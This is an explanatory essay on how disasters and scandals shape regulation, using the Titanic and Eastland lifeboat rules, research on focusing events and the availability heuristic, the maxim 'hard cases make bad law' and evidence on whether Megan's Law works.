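# How disasters and scandals shape regulation, and when extreme cases lead it astray

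## How a disaster becomes a rule, and how the rule can go wrong

Governments write many of their safety laws and ethics rules after a disaster or a scandal. This has happened in shipping, criminal law, medicines, research on human subjects, nuclear power, aviation, company accounting and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Political scientists call the trigger a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws the attention of the public and lawmakers to a problem at the same time. Some of the rules that follow fix the problem, others address the wrong one, and a few do more harm than they prevent. Telling which has happened takes some work, because people usually defend a rule by citing the event that prompted it. The wrecks of the Titanic in 1912 and the Eastland in 1915 illustrate most of these difficulties.

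### The Titanic and the lifeboat rules

The British liner Titanic struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic in April 1912 and sank, killing about 1,500 people. It had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the 2,201 people aboard, and the law allowed it to carry 3,547. Even so, it had more lifeboat places than the legal minimum of 962.

The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, traced that minimum to a table of 1894. The Board of Trade, the ministry then responsible for merchant shipping, set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, regardless of how many people it carried. The table's top category, "10,000 and upwards", required at least 16 boats with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. A further rule for emigrant ships added another three quarters of that capacity, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet, or room for 962 people at ten cubic feet each. When officials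 drew up the table, the largest emigrant steamer afloat was the Lucania, at 12,952 tons, compared with 46,328 tons for the later Titanic.

Specialists already knew about the gap. In 1886 a Board committee had pointed out that a ship carrying 1,200 people had to have boats for only 216 of them, and it had proposed doubling the boats and adding rafts until there was room for everyone. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry that he had left the 1894 table unchanged partly because he had found from the casualty record that Atlantic passenger travel was "the safest mode of travel in the world". He also said that ships were getting stronger, wireless was spreading, agreed routes kept vessels clear of ice, and owners already carried more boats than the law required. He doubted that a crew could launch more than 16 boats and some extras in a hurry. Lord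 Mersey, who led the inquiry, saw much force in these reasons but thought they did not excuse eighteen years without a revision.

In February 1911, after a question in the House of Commons, the Board had asked its principal officers to extend the table, and all of them proposed large increases. The strictest draft, by the principal ship surveyor, Mr. Archer, would have given the Titanic lifeboat space for everyone aboard when she sank in April 1912. But Archer also proposed a lower requirement for ships with good watertight compartments, which would have cut the Titanic's requirement to 1,750 places. He wanted the law to push owners towards ships that could serve as their own lifeboats. An advisory committee reported that July, but the table had not changed when the Titanic sailed.

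After the Titanic sank, almost everyone took the shortage of boats as the lesson. In the *United States Senate Inquiry*, one senator called it "a conceded fact" that the great loss of life came from too few boats. But the Marine Review, a trade journal, thought the crew probably could not have launched enough boats for everyone in the time available, and that a pronounced list could put half of a ship's boats out of use. It warned against "undue emphasis upon auxiliary life saving equipment" and put more trust in having wireless operators on duty day and night. The evacuation gives this view some support. The crew got 18 of the 20 boats away, many of them partly empty, and only about 700 people survived. Extra boats would not have filled the several hundred places left empty by poor organisation.

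The official response was broader than the popular lesson. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's 24 *Recommendations* called for boats for everyone on board, but also for stronger watertight subdivision, weekly drills, continuous wireless service and moderate speed at night near ice. Thirteen countries then met in London and agreed a convention on safety at sea in January 1914. Its 73 articles required lifeboats and lifejackets for all, drills, radio watches and a patrol to warn of icebergs, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. The First World War broke out before governments had ratified the convention, and only five of the thirteen ever did. The war kept it from coming into force, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements* by the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency. Governments agreed a new version in 1929,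 and the present one, dating from 1974, applies to 99 percent of the world's shipping.

The lifeboat provisions reached American law by another route, the Seamen's Act, which President Woodrow Wilson signed in March 1915 to take effect that November. A congressional report on the bill, reproduced by the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, described its lifeboat rules for ocean-going ships as substantially those of the London convention. The rules applied in modified form on the Great Lakes, which mattered because the lakes had a fleet of shallow, tall excursion steamers very unlike ocean liners.

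### The Eastland

One of them, the Eastland, was at a dock in the Chicago River on the morning of 24 July 1915, taking on 2,500 people for a company picnic, when it began to lean away from the quay. The chief engineer twice brought it upright by pumping ballast water. The third time, it kept leaning until water came in through hatches and open portholes, and it rolled onto its side in 20 feet of water while still tied up. It rolled too fast for anyone to launch a lifeboat, and 844 people died, 841 of them passengers.

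*Remembering The Eastland* (Christensen, 2015), an account by a retired Coast Guard captain, reports that in early July, just before the disaster, the owners added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing 10 to 14 tons, to the top deck. That spring they had also laid between 30 and nearly 60 tons of concrete over rotting wood on lower decks. Nobody calculated how either change affected the ship's balance. The ship had six lifeboats when it was new in 1903, and now carried 11, along with 37 rafts.

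In *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995), the economist and transport historian George Hilton argues that safety measures adopted after 1912 made a badly designed boat fatally top-heavy. In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, of a rival steamship company, had opposed the Seamen's Act and told a Senate committee that the extra equipment would probably capsize a Great Lakes ship. Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania* quotes his warning that some of them "would turn 'turtle'". Senators had some reason to discount a shipowner's forecast about a law that would cost shipowners money, but the forecast was right.

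The boats mattered because they affected the ship's metacentric height, which measures how strongly a ship returns upright after a small tilt. This is the distance from the ship's centre of gravity up to the metacentre, the point where a vertical line through the centre of the water's upward push crosses the centreline of the tilted hull. For small angles, the lever that rights the ship equals the metacentric height times the sine of the angle. Weight placed high on a ship raises its centre of gravity and reduces the metacentric height, and once that height falls to zero the ship no longer rights itself. Hilton put normal practice for such a vessel at two to four feet, fully loaded. By July 1915 the Eastland had four inches. At a tilt of ten degrees, that gives a righting lever of about 0.7 inches, whereas a metacentric height of two feet would give more than four inches.

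The last boats and rafts, added in July, used up a real part of a stability margin that was already almost gone. The ship displaced roughly 2,600 tons. By a rough calculation, if the equipment weighed 10 to 14 tons and sat 20 to 25 feet above her centre of gravity, it raised that centre by an inch to an inch and a half. Without it she would have had a margin of about five inches, still far below normal.

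The Eastland's history supports this. According to Christensen, the builders had apparently shortened the design by 60 feet and added a deck after working out its stability, and then never tested the result. In July 1904, a month after inspectors raised her capacity to 3,300, she nearly capsized with some 3,000 people aboard. She listed heavily in 1906 with 2,530, and again in 1912 while loading at Cleveland. One set of owners advertised a reward in newspapers for anyone who could show that she was unseaworthy. *Hundreds drown in Eastland disaster* (HISTORY.com editors, 2009) reports that a naval architect warned officials about her in 1913, and attributes the disaster to design faults that people knew about and never fixed. Yet in 1906, before most of the extra weight was added, she had survived nearly the same load as on the day of the disaster. Both Hilton's argument and the case against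 the original design can be true, because a sound ship would have stayed upright with the added boats and the Eastland might have lasted longer without them.

The Eastland's extra boats were added under a circular issued in April 1912 by the Steamboat Inspection Service, the federal agency that licensed passenger ships. The Seamen's Act, which popular accounts blame, was still four months from taking effect. The circular tied the number of boats a ship needed to the number of people she carried. An owner could comply by carrying fewer people, and in 1913 the Eastland's limit fell accordingly from 2,200 to 2,000. By 1915 she had new owners, who worried that the Act would cut her capacity further and wanted a higher limit. The broadcaster WTTW describes the increase as a way to make up for a summer of small crowds. The boats and rafts added in July qualified the ship for a licence to carry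 2,500 passengers and 70 crew. At 140 pounds each, the 500 passengers above the 1913 limit would weigh 35 tons, well over twice as much as the added boats and rafts. The circular gave owners a reason to add weight high on a ship, and no rule required anyone to check whether she could safely carry it.

Investigators found that gap quickly. The Secretary of Commerce, William Redfield, asked the district's supervising inspector whether his staff could calculate the metacentric height of the vessels they inspected. "No, we could not," he answered. Within two weeks Chicago required stability tests for big lake steamers, and engineers stacked 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each along one side of another excursion ship to see how far it would lean. Federal law changed more slowly. An act of 1917 gave district supervisors control over increases in passenger numbers, but the proposal for a board of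 naval architects to approve ship designs went unadopted for years. Christensen reports that every recommendation of the federal board of inquiry eventually became law or regulation.

### From event to law

A lifeboat rule that had stalled since 1886 passed easily after April 1912. The standard explanation for this kind of change comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three more or less independent streams in government: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and the balance of interests. A policy window is a short period when the three meet and a law can pass that could not pass before. A disaster or a change of government can open one. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs keep their proposals ready and attach them to whatever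 problem has just drawn attention.

A disaster can create the pressure to pass proposals that already exist, whether or not they address its cause. By 1911, British officials had a longer table of lifeboat requirements on file, but they were under no pressure to use it until the Titanic sank the following April. In America, the law was less closely tied to the disaster. Andrew Furuseth, the president of the International Seamen's Union, had campaigned for sailors' rights for twenty years, and the sinking helped to carry his bill. *An Act To promote the welfare of American seamen* (1915) deals at length with wages, watches and sleeping quarters. It bans flogging, replaces prison for desertion with loss of pay, and doubles the daily butter ration from one ounce to two. Much of this was overdue, but none of it had any bearing on the collision with the iceberg.

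Some opportunities for reform after a disaster lead to little change. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997), the first full study of focusing events, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills because the damage was so visible. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

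*Lessons of Disaster* (Birkland, 2006) distinguishes three effects of a catastrophe that people often confuse. An event can put a problem on the agenda, so that politicians talk about it. It can change policy, so that a law or regulation passes. And it can produce learning, so that officials understand the problem better and act on what the event showed. Birkland argues that moving beyond attention requires media coverage, a public that feels affected, organised advocates and existing policy ideas. Disasters often draw attention without producing learning, even when a law follows.

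Birkland's history of American disaster policy shows how a law can pass without changing what officials do. Engineers and social scientists had long agreed that limiting damage beforehand, with building codes and controls on where people build, is cheaper than paying for relief. In 1988 Congress passed a law to fund such measures, but the money became available only after a disaster, and through mid-1996 it came to less than 2 percent of what the government spent on general relief. Communities wrote the required plans and then spent the grants on unrelated projects. Birkland judged that officials had not changed their behaviour, and that this was because fast, generous relief wins more gratitude than limiting the damage beforehand.

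A reform can also be based on the wrong lesson. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress placed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) inside a new Department of Homeland Security. Yet Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), found little in the attacks to suggest that emergency management had failed. Despite breakdowns in communication, the response in New York and at the Pentagon was reasonably well organised for an event of that size. Failures of intelligence, military planning and immigration control explained far more of what went wrong. He argues that the new emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, as the response to Hurricane Katrina suggested in 2005. The administration answered that a storm like Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency, and Birkland acknowledges that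 FEMA's decline began before the attacks.

### Why one event weighs so much

Part of the explanation is that people tend to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic in a 1973 paper. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of men's and women's names in which the names of one sex were slightly fewer but more famous. Most listeners said that sex had more names on the list. The shortcut works well enough in daily life because common things are usually easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, as when a shipwreck is on every front page.

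Probability neglect is a separate mistake, in which a person reacts to how bad an outcome would be and ignores how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the phrase, drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001). They asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. For a loss of $20 in cash, the median answers were $1 and $18. The students roughly adjusted for the odds when only money was at stake, but dread of the shock made the odds almost irrelevant. Statistics will correct a false impression of how common a danger is, but they do little for a person who isn't weighing its likelihood and may already know it is rare.

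Individuals make both mistakes, but in 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein explained how they can spread through a whole society, in a process they called an availability cascade. People who know little about a risk treat other people's alarm as evidence of danger, and when they voice alarm themselves, others treat that as evidence too. Some people privately doubt the danger but keep quiet because saying so can look callous. As people repeat the warnings, the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more common, which leads to more repetition. Activists, journalists and politicians can deliberately start this process or intensify it. Kuran and Sunstein's leading example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. Fear about it in the late 1970s helped to produce the federal Superfund law on toxic waste sites, although Kuran and Sunstein thought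 the evidence of harm to residents remained weak.

People who use the theory tend to forget that a cascade can spread a true alarm as well as a false one. In 1912 people on both sides of the Atlantic told each other that large liners had too few lifeboats. Many knew only what they had read, but they were right. Showing that a belief spread by imitation doesn't settle whether it is correct. To find that out, someone has to check the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs among all the occasions on which it could. A related problem, discussed in the next section, is that the case everyone remembers may differ from most of the cases the new rule will cover.

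### When a strong reaction is rational

Nor is a sharp change of mind after one event always a mistake. Take a nuclear industry whose whole relevant experience amounts to one serious accident in 10,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Over the next 1,000 reactor-years there is one more accident. A simple way to revise the estimate is to pool old and new experience:

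new estimate = (earlier accidents + new accidents) / (earlier years + new years)

That gives 2 accidents in 11,000 reactor-years, up from 1 in 10,000. A single accident has raised the estimated risk by 82 percent. With 400 reactors, we would now expect an accident about every 14 years instead of every 25.

Had the 1,000 reactor-years passed quietly, the estimate would have fallen by only 9 percent, to 1 in 11,000. The estimate must move this unevenly because a quiet stretch had about a 91 percent chance on the original evidence, and the many small falls have to balance the few large jumps. An observer who becomes slightly calmer in most years and much more worried in a few is therefore reacting as a good statistician would, though the pattern can look like hysteria.

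The estimate jumps less when the industry has more experience behind it. Suppose the industry had started with 100 accidents in a million reactor-years, which is the same rate. One more accident in the next 1,000 reactor-years makes it 101 in 1,001,000, and the estimate rises by less than 1 percent. A single accident therefore changes the estimate much more for a new technology than for one with a long record.

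The safety record depends on which ships are counted. Chalmers counted the whole Atlantic passenger trade and found it remarkably safe. But ships of the Titanic's size were new. Her sister ship, the Olympic, had been in service for less than a year, so there was almost no experience of liners above 40,000 tons, and the loss of one on her maiden voyage was a large part of it. A wreck also provides information about causes that a count of accidents leaves out. Before April 1912 Archer had been ready to accept good watertight compartments in place of some boats. He withdrew the idea after the compartments of the newest liner afloat failed to keep her from sinking, which seems a fair response.

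Still, the arithmetic justifies only a limited amount of extra concern. A tiny risk can double and remain tiny. A precaution that wasn't worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 10,000 may be worthwhile at 2 in 11,000, but only if it was already fairly close.

### A test for the rules

Whether a precaution is worth having depends on three quantities, and the same sum serves for a lifeboat law, a drug law or a rule about research:

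net effect = expected harm averted − cost − new harm caused

Expected harm averted is the reduction in the chance of each bad outcome, multiplied by how bad it is. Cost includes money, time and any useful activity the rule prevents. New harm is damage that would not have occurred without the rule. Suppose a rule adds lifeboats to a fleet of ships, which cuts the yearly chance of a wreck that drowns 1,000 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. This saves an average of five lives a year. If the boats' weight also creates a 1 in 400 yearly chance that a ship will capsize and drown 800 people, an average of two lives a year are lost, and the rule saves three lives a year before costs are counted. If that chance is 1 in 100 instead, eight lives a year are lost, and the rule does more harm than good even if it costs nothing. The same law could easily save lives overall on ocean liners but lead to more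 deaths on shallow lake steamers. Weighing lives, money and lost opportunities on one scale requires judgments on which reasonable people differ, so a close result is weak evidence for or against a rule.

A rule can fail this test in different ways, each needing a different fix. An overcorrection has costs and side effects that exceed the harm it prevents. A mistargeted rule doesn't address what caused the event or what causes most of the harm. It may cost little, but it leaves the danger in place, as Birkland says of the upheaval in emergency management after September 11. An under-reaction is weaker than the evidence justifies. For example, the 1894 boat table stayed unchanged for eighteen years while ships more than tripled in size. Inspectors also under-reacted after the Eastland nearly capsized in 1904, cutting her capacity back to 2,800 without asking for a stability test. These failures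 can overlap. The American lifeboat rules did too little to ensure stability and possibly required too many boats on some ships.

Calling the lifeboat rules an overcorrection because of the Eastland alone would repeat the error of judging a whole class of ships by its worst member. The Eastland was exceptionally unstable, her owners wanted a licence to carry more passengers, and other lake steamers added lifeboats without capsizing. Judging the rules would require knowing how many people they saved on every other ship.

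Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. The disasters a rule prevents can't be counted because they never happen. Safety can also improve for other reasons. Wireless spread and hulls improved in the same years as lifeboat laws, and British officials were already revising their table of lifeboat requirements before the Titanic sailed, so some of the improvement would have come anyway. Lawmakers tend to act after an unusually bad run, and things generally look better after such a run whatever they do.

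When disasters are rare, it is harder to tell whether a rule has worked. The United States has not had such a loss of life on a passenger vessel since 1915, and Christensen credits the reforms that followed. By his account, only two American ship disasters had killed more people, in 1865 and 1904, which makes three on that scale in about fifty years. At that rate, there would be a 55 percent chance of ten years without one even if safety had not improved, so for a long while nobody could have known whether the reforms worked. The chance of a century without one would be only about 1 in 400, so something must have changed. But over that century Americans also took to cars and largely gave up excursion steamers, and the count of disasters doesn't show how much of the change came from safer ships and how much from fewer passengers.

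A programme may be ended before there has been time to show whether it works. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency began Project Impact, which funded local partnerships to reduce damage from future disasters. When an earthquake shook Washington State in 2001, Seattle suffered relatively little damage, and supporters credited the project. They had no firm evidence, because few disasters had yet tested it and almost nobody had evaluated it. The Bush administration called it ineffective and ended it that year.

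## "Hard cases make bad law": the maxim and Megan's Law

Lawyers warned against basing rules on one striking event long before psychologists studied the habit. People now usually take their saying, "hard cases make bad law", to mean that an extreme case is a poor basis for a rule that will mostly govern ordinary ones. On this reading, the danger is that the case is unrepresentative, as the Eastland was of lake steamers. The two judges who made the saying famous were worried about other dangers, and the law later went against both of them.

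### The coachman and the railways

The saying was already familiar in 1837, when a judge quoted it in a dispute over whether a mother had to pay for her children's upkeep. Its best-known early appearance is in the Court of Exchequer's *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). In August 1840, Winterbottom was driving a mail coach from Cheshire to Holyhead when it broke down because of hidden defects and threw him from his seat, laming him for life. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it safe. Winterbottom worked for other contractors, who had agreed to provide the horses and drivers, so he had no contract with Wright. The court had to decide whether he could sue Wright anyway.

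The judges decided that Winterbottom could not sue. Lord Abinger, who presided, feared "an infinity of actions", since if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by. Baron Alderson thought that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, it would have no reason not to go fifty. He added that Winterbottom could have avoided the hardship by making himself a party to the contract, though a hired coachman could hardly have done that. Baron Rolfe agreed that it was hard on the man to have no remedy but said that this ought not to influence the court: "Hard cases, it has been frequently observed, are apt to introduce bad law."

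Rolfe used "hard" to mean pitiable. The judges did not find the case difficult, and Abinger wanted to leave no doubt about the answer. Lawyers today more often call a case hard when existing law gives no clear answer. The risks differ because a pitiable case tempts a judge to bend a clear rule, while a difficult one forces the judge to make a new rule with little guidance.

Pity for Winterbottom could have swayed the court, but so could a much more memorable disaster. Wright's lawyer warned that if Winterbottom won, every victim of the accident on the Versailles railway could sue the maker of the broken axle. That crash had killed dozens of people only a month before. The judges had just heard this argument when they refused to let one man's injury move them.

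The liability the lawyer warned of is now ordinary law. In 1916 New York's highest court allowed a motorist to sue the manufacturer of a car with a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. The House of Lords reached much the same result in 1932, for a woman who said she had fallen ill after finding a snail in her ginger beer. Before these decisions, people injured by careless manufacturers usually had no remedy unless they had dealt with them directly, apart from a few exceptions such as goods dangerous in themselves. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* treats both decisions as plain examples of judges making new law. In the ginger beer case, Lord Atkin thought *Winterbottom* had been correctly decided on the coachman's narrow claim, which rested entirely on Wright's contract, but he found some of Abinger's remarks too broad.

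The history of *Winterbottom* is therefore awkward for the maxim it made famous. In 1923 the American legal scholar Arthur Corbin argued that hard cases make good law at least as often as bad, because an obviously unjust result leads judges to abandon or get around the rule behind it. The English judge Lord Denning wanted lawyers to stop using the phrase, and complained in a 1974 case that it amounted to saying that unjust decisions make good law.

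In 1904, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes extended the saying from pitiable cases to famous ones. President Theodore Roosevelt's administration had sued to break up the Northern Securities Company, which held most of the shares in two competing railways, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. Holmes wrote in dissent that "great cases like hard cases make bad law." He argued that people call a case great because of some "immediate overwhelming interest which appeals to the feelings and distorts the judgment", and that such interest puts "a kind of hydraulic pressure" on judges that bends even settled principles.

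Holmes also proposed a way to resist the pressure. The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a crime to restrain or monopolise trade between the states, whatever the size of the business, so he said judges should read its words as if the question were whether "two small exporting grocers should go to jail". This is a useful check on whether a case's fame has changed how a judge reads a law, but it didn't persuade the majority. Holmes may have been right about the pressure, yet the principle that came out of the case has lasted, and ten years later Congress expressly banned companies from buying a competitor's shares where this would substantially lessen competition.

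### How an odd case becomes a general rule

Rolfe worried about sympathy and Holmes about publicity, while the modern version of the argument, made by the legal scholar Schauer and the economist Zeckhauser in *The Trouble with Cases* (2010), concerns how typical a case is. They start from the fact that a policy covers many acts by many people. An official choosing a speed limit needs to know the whole range of drivers on the road, because the best limit suits neither the worst driver nor the best. Before banning phone use while driving, a legislature would want to know how many drivers use phones and how, how many accidents result, and how a ban would change all this, none of which it can learn from one terrible crash.

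Courts often make general rules while deciding single disputes, but the disputes they see are unrepresentative. Most events lead to no dispute, and most disputes never become lawsuits. Most lawsuits settle, most losers do not appeal, and many appeals end without a published opinion. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that unusual cases are more likely than ordinary ones to get through each of these steps. A cigarette company might settle two dozen claims, accept the verdict in a dozen more, and appeal the one in which the smoker ignored especially obvious warnings and kept smoking after falling ill. A lawyer for smokers would instead appeal for the most sympathetic client.

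Even a mild preference for odd cases at each of five steps can badly skew the final sample. To use invented numbers, suppose that one event in 100 is odd, and that odd events are twice as likely as ordinary ones to pass each step. The ratio of odd to ordinary events then grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, from 1 to 99 at the start to 32 to 99 at the end, so about a quarter of the published appeals concern odd events. If odd events are three times as likely to pass each step, the factor is 243 and the share is 71 percent.

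An unusual case would do little harm if judges recognised it as unusual and made a rule only for cases like it. But the case in front of a judge comes to mind most easily, so through the availability heuristic it tends to look typical. Having to decide the case also narrows the judge's attention to its facts. An appeal court has no investigators to find out what other cases look like, and the parties have little reason to tell it. Holmes admired the way judges settle the dispute first and work out the principle afterwards, and he thought only great and hard cases distorted that principle. In his earlier article, Schauer suspects that any case will distort it, simply because a judge has to resolve the case.

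Schauer and Zeckhauser call this outcome the penumbra problem. They compare a policy to a beam of light and the case to an object in it. A rule should apply within the object's shadow, to situations that match the case on the points that matter. But vivid cases seem to cast larger shadows than they do, so the rule spreads into the penumbra, the half-lit fringe where situations resemble the case only partly.

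Schauer and Zeckhauser's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1964. Civil rights leaders had placed an advertisement in the newspaper criticising the treatment of demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama, and the city commissioner in charge of the police sued for libel. The errors in the advertisement were mostly trivial, few copies of the paper had sold in Alabama, and the commissioner's reputation had probably not suffered, yet a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a public official can win a libel case only with convincing proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That rule also governs far more ordinary cases, such as a newspaper wrongly accusing a local official of financial misconduct. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the Court would almost certainly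 have written a different rule if it had been deciding a case like that. They point out that no other country has followed the American rule, though they allow that it may still be a good one.

But *Sullivan* was less unusual than this suggests. Southern officials were using libel suits to punish national news organisations for covering the civil rights movement, and Justice Hugo Black wrote in a separate opinion that Alabama officials had eleven suits pending against the New York Times alone, for $5.6 million. Although the case was unusual among libel suits in general, it was typical of the abuse the Court wanted to stop. Whether a case is representative depends on the group it is compared with, and arguments about representativeness are often about which group to use.

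A jury's verdict can distort behaviour even when no judge announces a rule. After a customer won damages from McDonald's over a spill of very hot coffee, other restaurants knew about the verdict but were much less likely to know about the claims that courts had dismissed, and nobody reports on the billions of hot drinks that hurt no one. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee became cooler across America as a result, although they offer no measurements. Slightly cooler coffee is a small loss, but the same reaction does more harm when it leads a surgeon to refuse a risky operation that might save a life, or a newspaper to drop an investigation.

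Legislatures should in principle do better than courts, because they don't have to wait for a lawsuit and can call for any evidence they like, but many also legislate from single cases and name the laws after victims. The federal Jeanne Clery Act on campus crime, Idaho's Cassie's Law on violent dating partners and New York's Jenna's Law on the release of violent offenders are American examples. The Brady Law on gun sales is named after President Reagan's press secretary, James Brady, whom a gunman severely wounded while trying to kill the president, though gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. Schauer and Zeckhauser think legislators may privately recognise that such a law is somewhat misdirected, but feel unable to resist public outrage or refuse a grieving family a memorial. A law named after a victim is also very hard to pass if it would not have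 helped that victim, even when the typical victim needs something else.

### Whether later cases correct the first one

One objection is that a single odd case does little damage if hundreds of others follow and courts refine the rule each time. A referee raised a version of this objection, and Schauer and Zeckhauser answered with a simulation. Each imaginary lawsuit gets a random score on one or more dimensions, with higher scores favouring the plaintiff. In a securities case, the dimensions might be how badly the defendant misled investors and how far the plaintiff relied on the defendant's statements. The courts apply a fixed line between liable and not liable, but the lawyers can see only past results. A defendant is sure to lose if an earlier defendant lost with scores no higher on any dimension, and sure to win if an earlier one won with scores at least as high on every dimension. Every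 other case remains open to dispute.

The table gives the chance that a new case is still open, with each figure based on 1,000 simulated histories.

| Earlier cases | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.9% | 57.5% | 80.4% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 20.6% | 48.8% | 100% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 10.2% | 29.7% | 99.5% |

The results for one dimension can be checked by hand. The only open cases are those between the worst conduct that has escaped liability and the mildest that has incurred it. With n earlier cases scattered at random along a scale from 0 to 1, the nearest one on each side of the threshold for liability is about 1/n away, so the gap is about 2/n wide, or 2 percent of the scale after 100 cases.

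Precedents settle far fewer cases when several factors matter, because a new case has to be at least as bad as an old one, or at least as mild, on every factor. The chance that one random case scores higher than another on every factor is 1 in 2 with one factor, 1 in 4 with two and 1 in 1,024 with ten. With ten factors, even 100 precedents settle very few new cases.

The simulation probably understates how much people learn from precedent. It counts a case as open even if it is far worse than an earlier losing case on nine dimensions and only slightly milder on the tenth, although a sensible lawyer would settle it. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that people often would. The earlier cases are also drawn at random, whereas real litigants fight mainly over unclear cases, whose outcomes are the most informative. But precedent may also be harder to learn from in practice, because real disputes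 can differ in dozens of ways, the two sides disagree about the facts, and a jury does not disclose how close it came to deciding the other way.

More importantly, the simulation measures how uncertain the law remains, not how good it is. The rule in *Winterbottom* was clear enough for lawyers to predict many results from it, and it lasted for generations. More cases of the same kind would have made it even more predictable but no fairer.

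### Megan's Law

Some of the best evidence on what laws named after victims do comes from the most famous of them, Megan's Law. In July 1994 Jesse Timmendequas lured Megan Kanka, aged seven, into his house in Hamilton Township, New Jersey, where he raped and killed her. He lived across the street from her family and had two earlier convictions for sexual offences against young girls. Her parents had not known about the convictions, and they campaigned for a right to be told. New Jersey passed Megan's Law about three months after her death.

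The name "Megan's Law" is used for two different measures. Registration requires people convicted of sexual offences to give the police their address and keep it up to date. Notification passes such information on to neighbours or the public. Registration is the older measure. California began it in 1947, and a 1994 federal law, named after Jacob Wetterling, a boy abducted in Minnesota in 1989, required every state to set up a register. Washington State had already tried notification when Megan's case led Congress to require it of every state in 1996.

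Megan's murder differed from most sexual offences against children, though not in every respect. In a 2000 report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Howard Snyder analysed police records from twelve states and found that, when the victim was under 18, about 34 percent of offenders were relatives, 59 percent were acquaintances and only 7 percent were strangers. A neighbour from across the street would normally count as an acquaintance, so in this respect the case was more typical than an attack by a stranger. Such killings are extremely rare, however, and the killer's earlier convictions for sexual offences were also unusual. Jeffrey Sandler, Naomi Freeman and Kelly Socia reported in 2008 that over 95 percent of arrests for sexual offences in New York State were of people with no earlier conviction for one.

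That figure means a register can directly prevent only a small share of offences. If people on it commit 5 percent of offences, a law that halved their offending would cut the total by 2.5 percent. A larger effect would have to come from deterring people who are not yet on the register. The maximum direct effect is somewhat uncertain, because arrests miss most sexual abuse and some people arrested for the first time had offended before without being caught.

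Schauer and Zeckhauser say Megan's case may well be representative of the problem the law was meant to prevent, and they do not count it among their clear examples of distortion. The case is representative if the problem is convicted offenders living unnoticed near children. But if the problem is child sexual abuse in general, a representative case would more likely have involved a relative or family friend with a clean record, and a list of past offenders would not have helped the child's parents.

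Sandler, Freeman and Socia also tested whether New York's law had worked, using arrest records from 1986 to 2006 to compare trends before and after the state's register began in 1996. They looked separately at rape and child molestation, and at people with and without earlier convictions, and found no evidence that the law had reduced offending in any of these groups. The study covers only one state, so another change at about the same time could have affected the results. Arrests also depend on how hard the police are looking, not just on how much crime there is.

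The economists J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff tried to get around both difficulties in a 2011 paper. They used offences reported to the police in 15 states, which had introduced registration and notification at different times. This let them compare states that had just adopted a measure with states that had not, and separate the effect of registration from that of notification. They also accounted for the number of people on each register, because a register can help the police find only the people listed on it.

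Prescott and Rockoff estimated that a sex offender register of average size reduced reported sexual offences by about 13 percent. Most of the fall was in offences against acquaintances, neighbours and others close to the offender, with little sign of a fall in attacks by strangers. Registration probably works because the police know whom to watch and question, and offenders know this. Many people support registration because they fear strangers, but it seems to have done most to protect children and adults from people they know, who commit most sexual offences.

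The threat of public notification seemed to deter people who had not yet been convicted, but people already on a register became more likely to reoffend once the public could see their names. Prescott and Rockoff explain both results with a simple model in which a person weighs crime against a law-abiding life. The prospect of exposure makes conviction more frightening for someone with a job, a home and a reputation to lose. Someone already exposed may have lost all three, and so has less reason to stay out of prison. As a register grows, the increase in reoffending offsets more of the deterrence.

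In 2021 the criminologists Kristen Zgoba and Meghan Mitchell pooled 18 studies covering 474,640 people released from custody. They compared people subject to registration and notification with people who were not, and found no statistically significant effect on reoffending. This held for both sexual and other crimes, and whether the studies counted arrests or convictions.

This finding is compatible with the 13 percent fall because the two results measure different things. Studies of reoffending follow people who already have a conviction, so they cannot show whether the laws deter the much larger number who don't. They also usually test registration and notification together. If registration makes offending less likely and notification makes it more likely, the combined effect could be close to zero even though each measure has an effect. A result that is not statistically significant is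 also consistent with a small effect in either direction.

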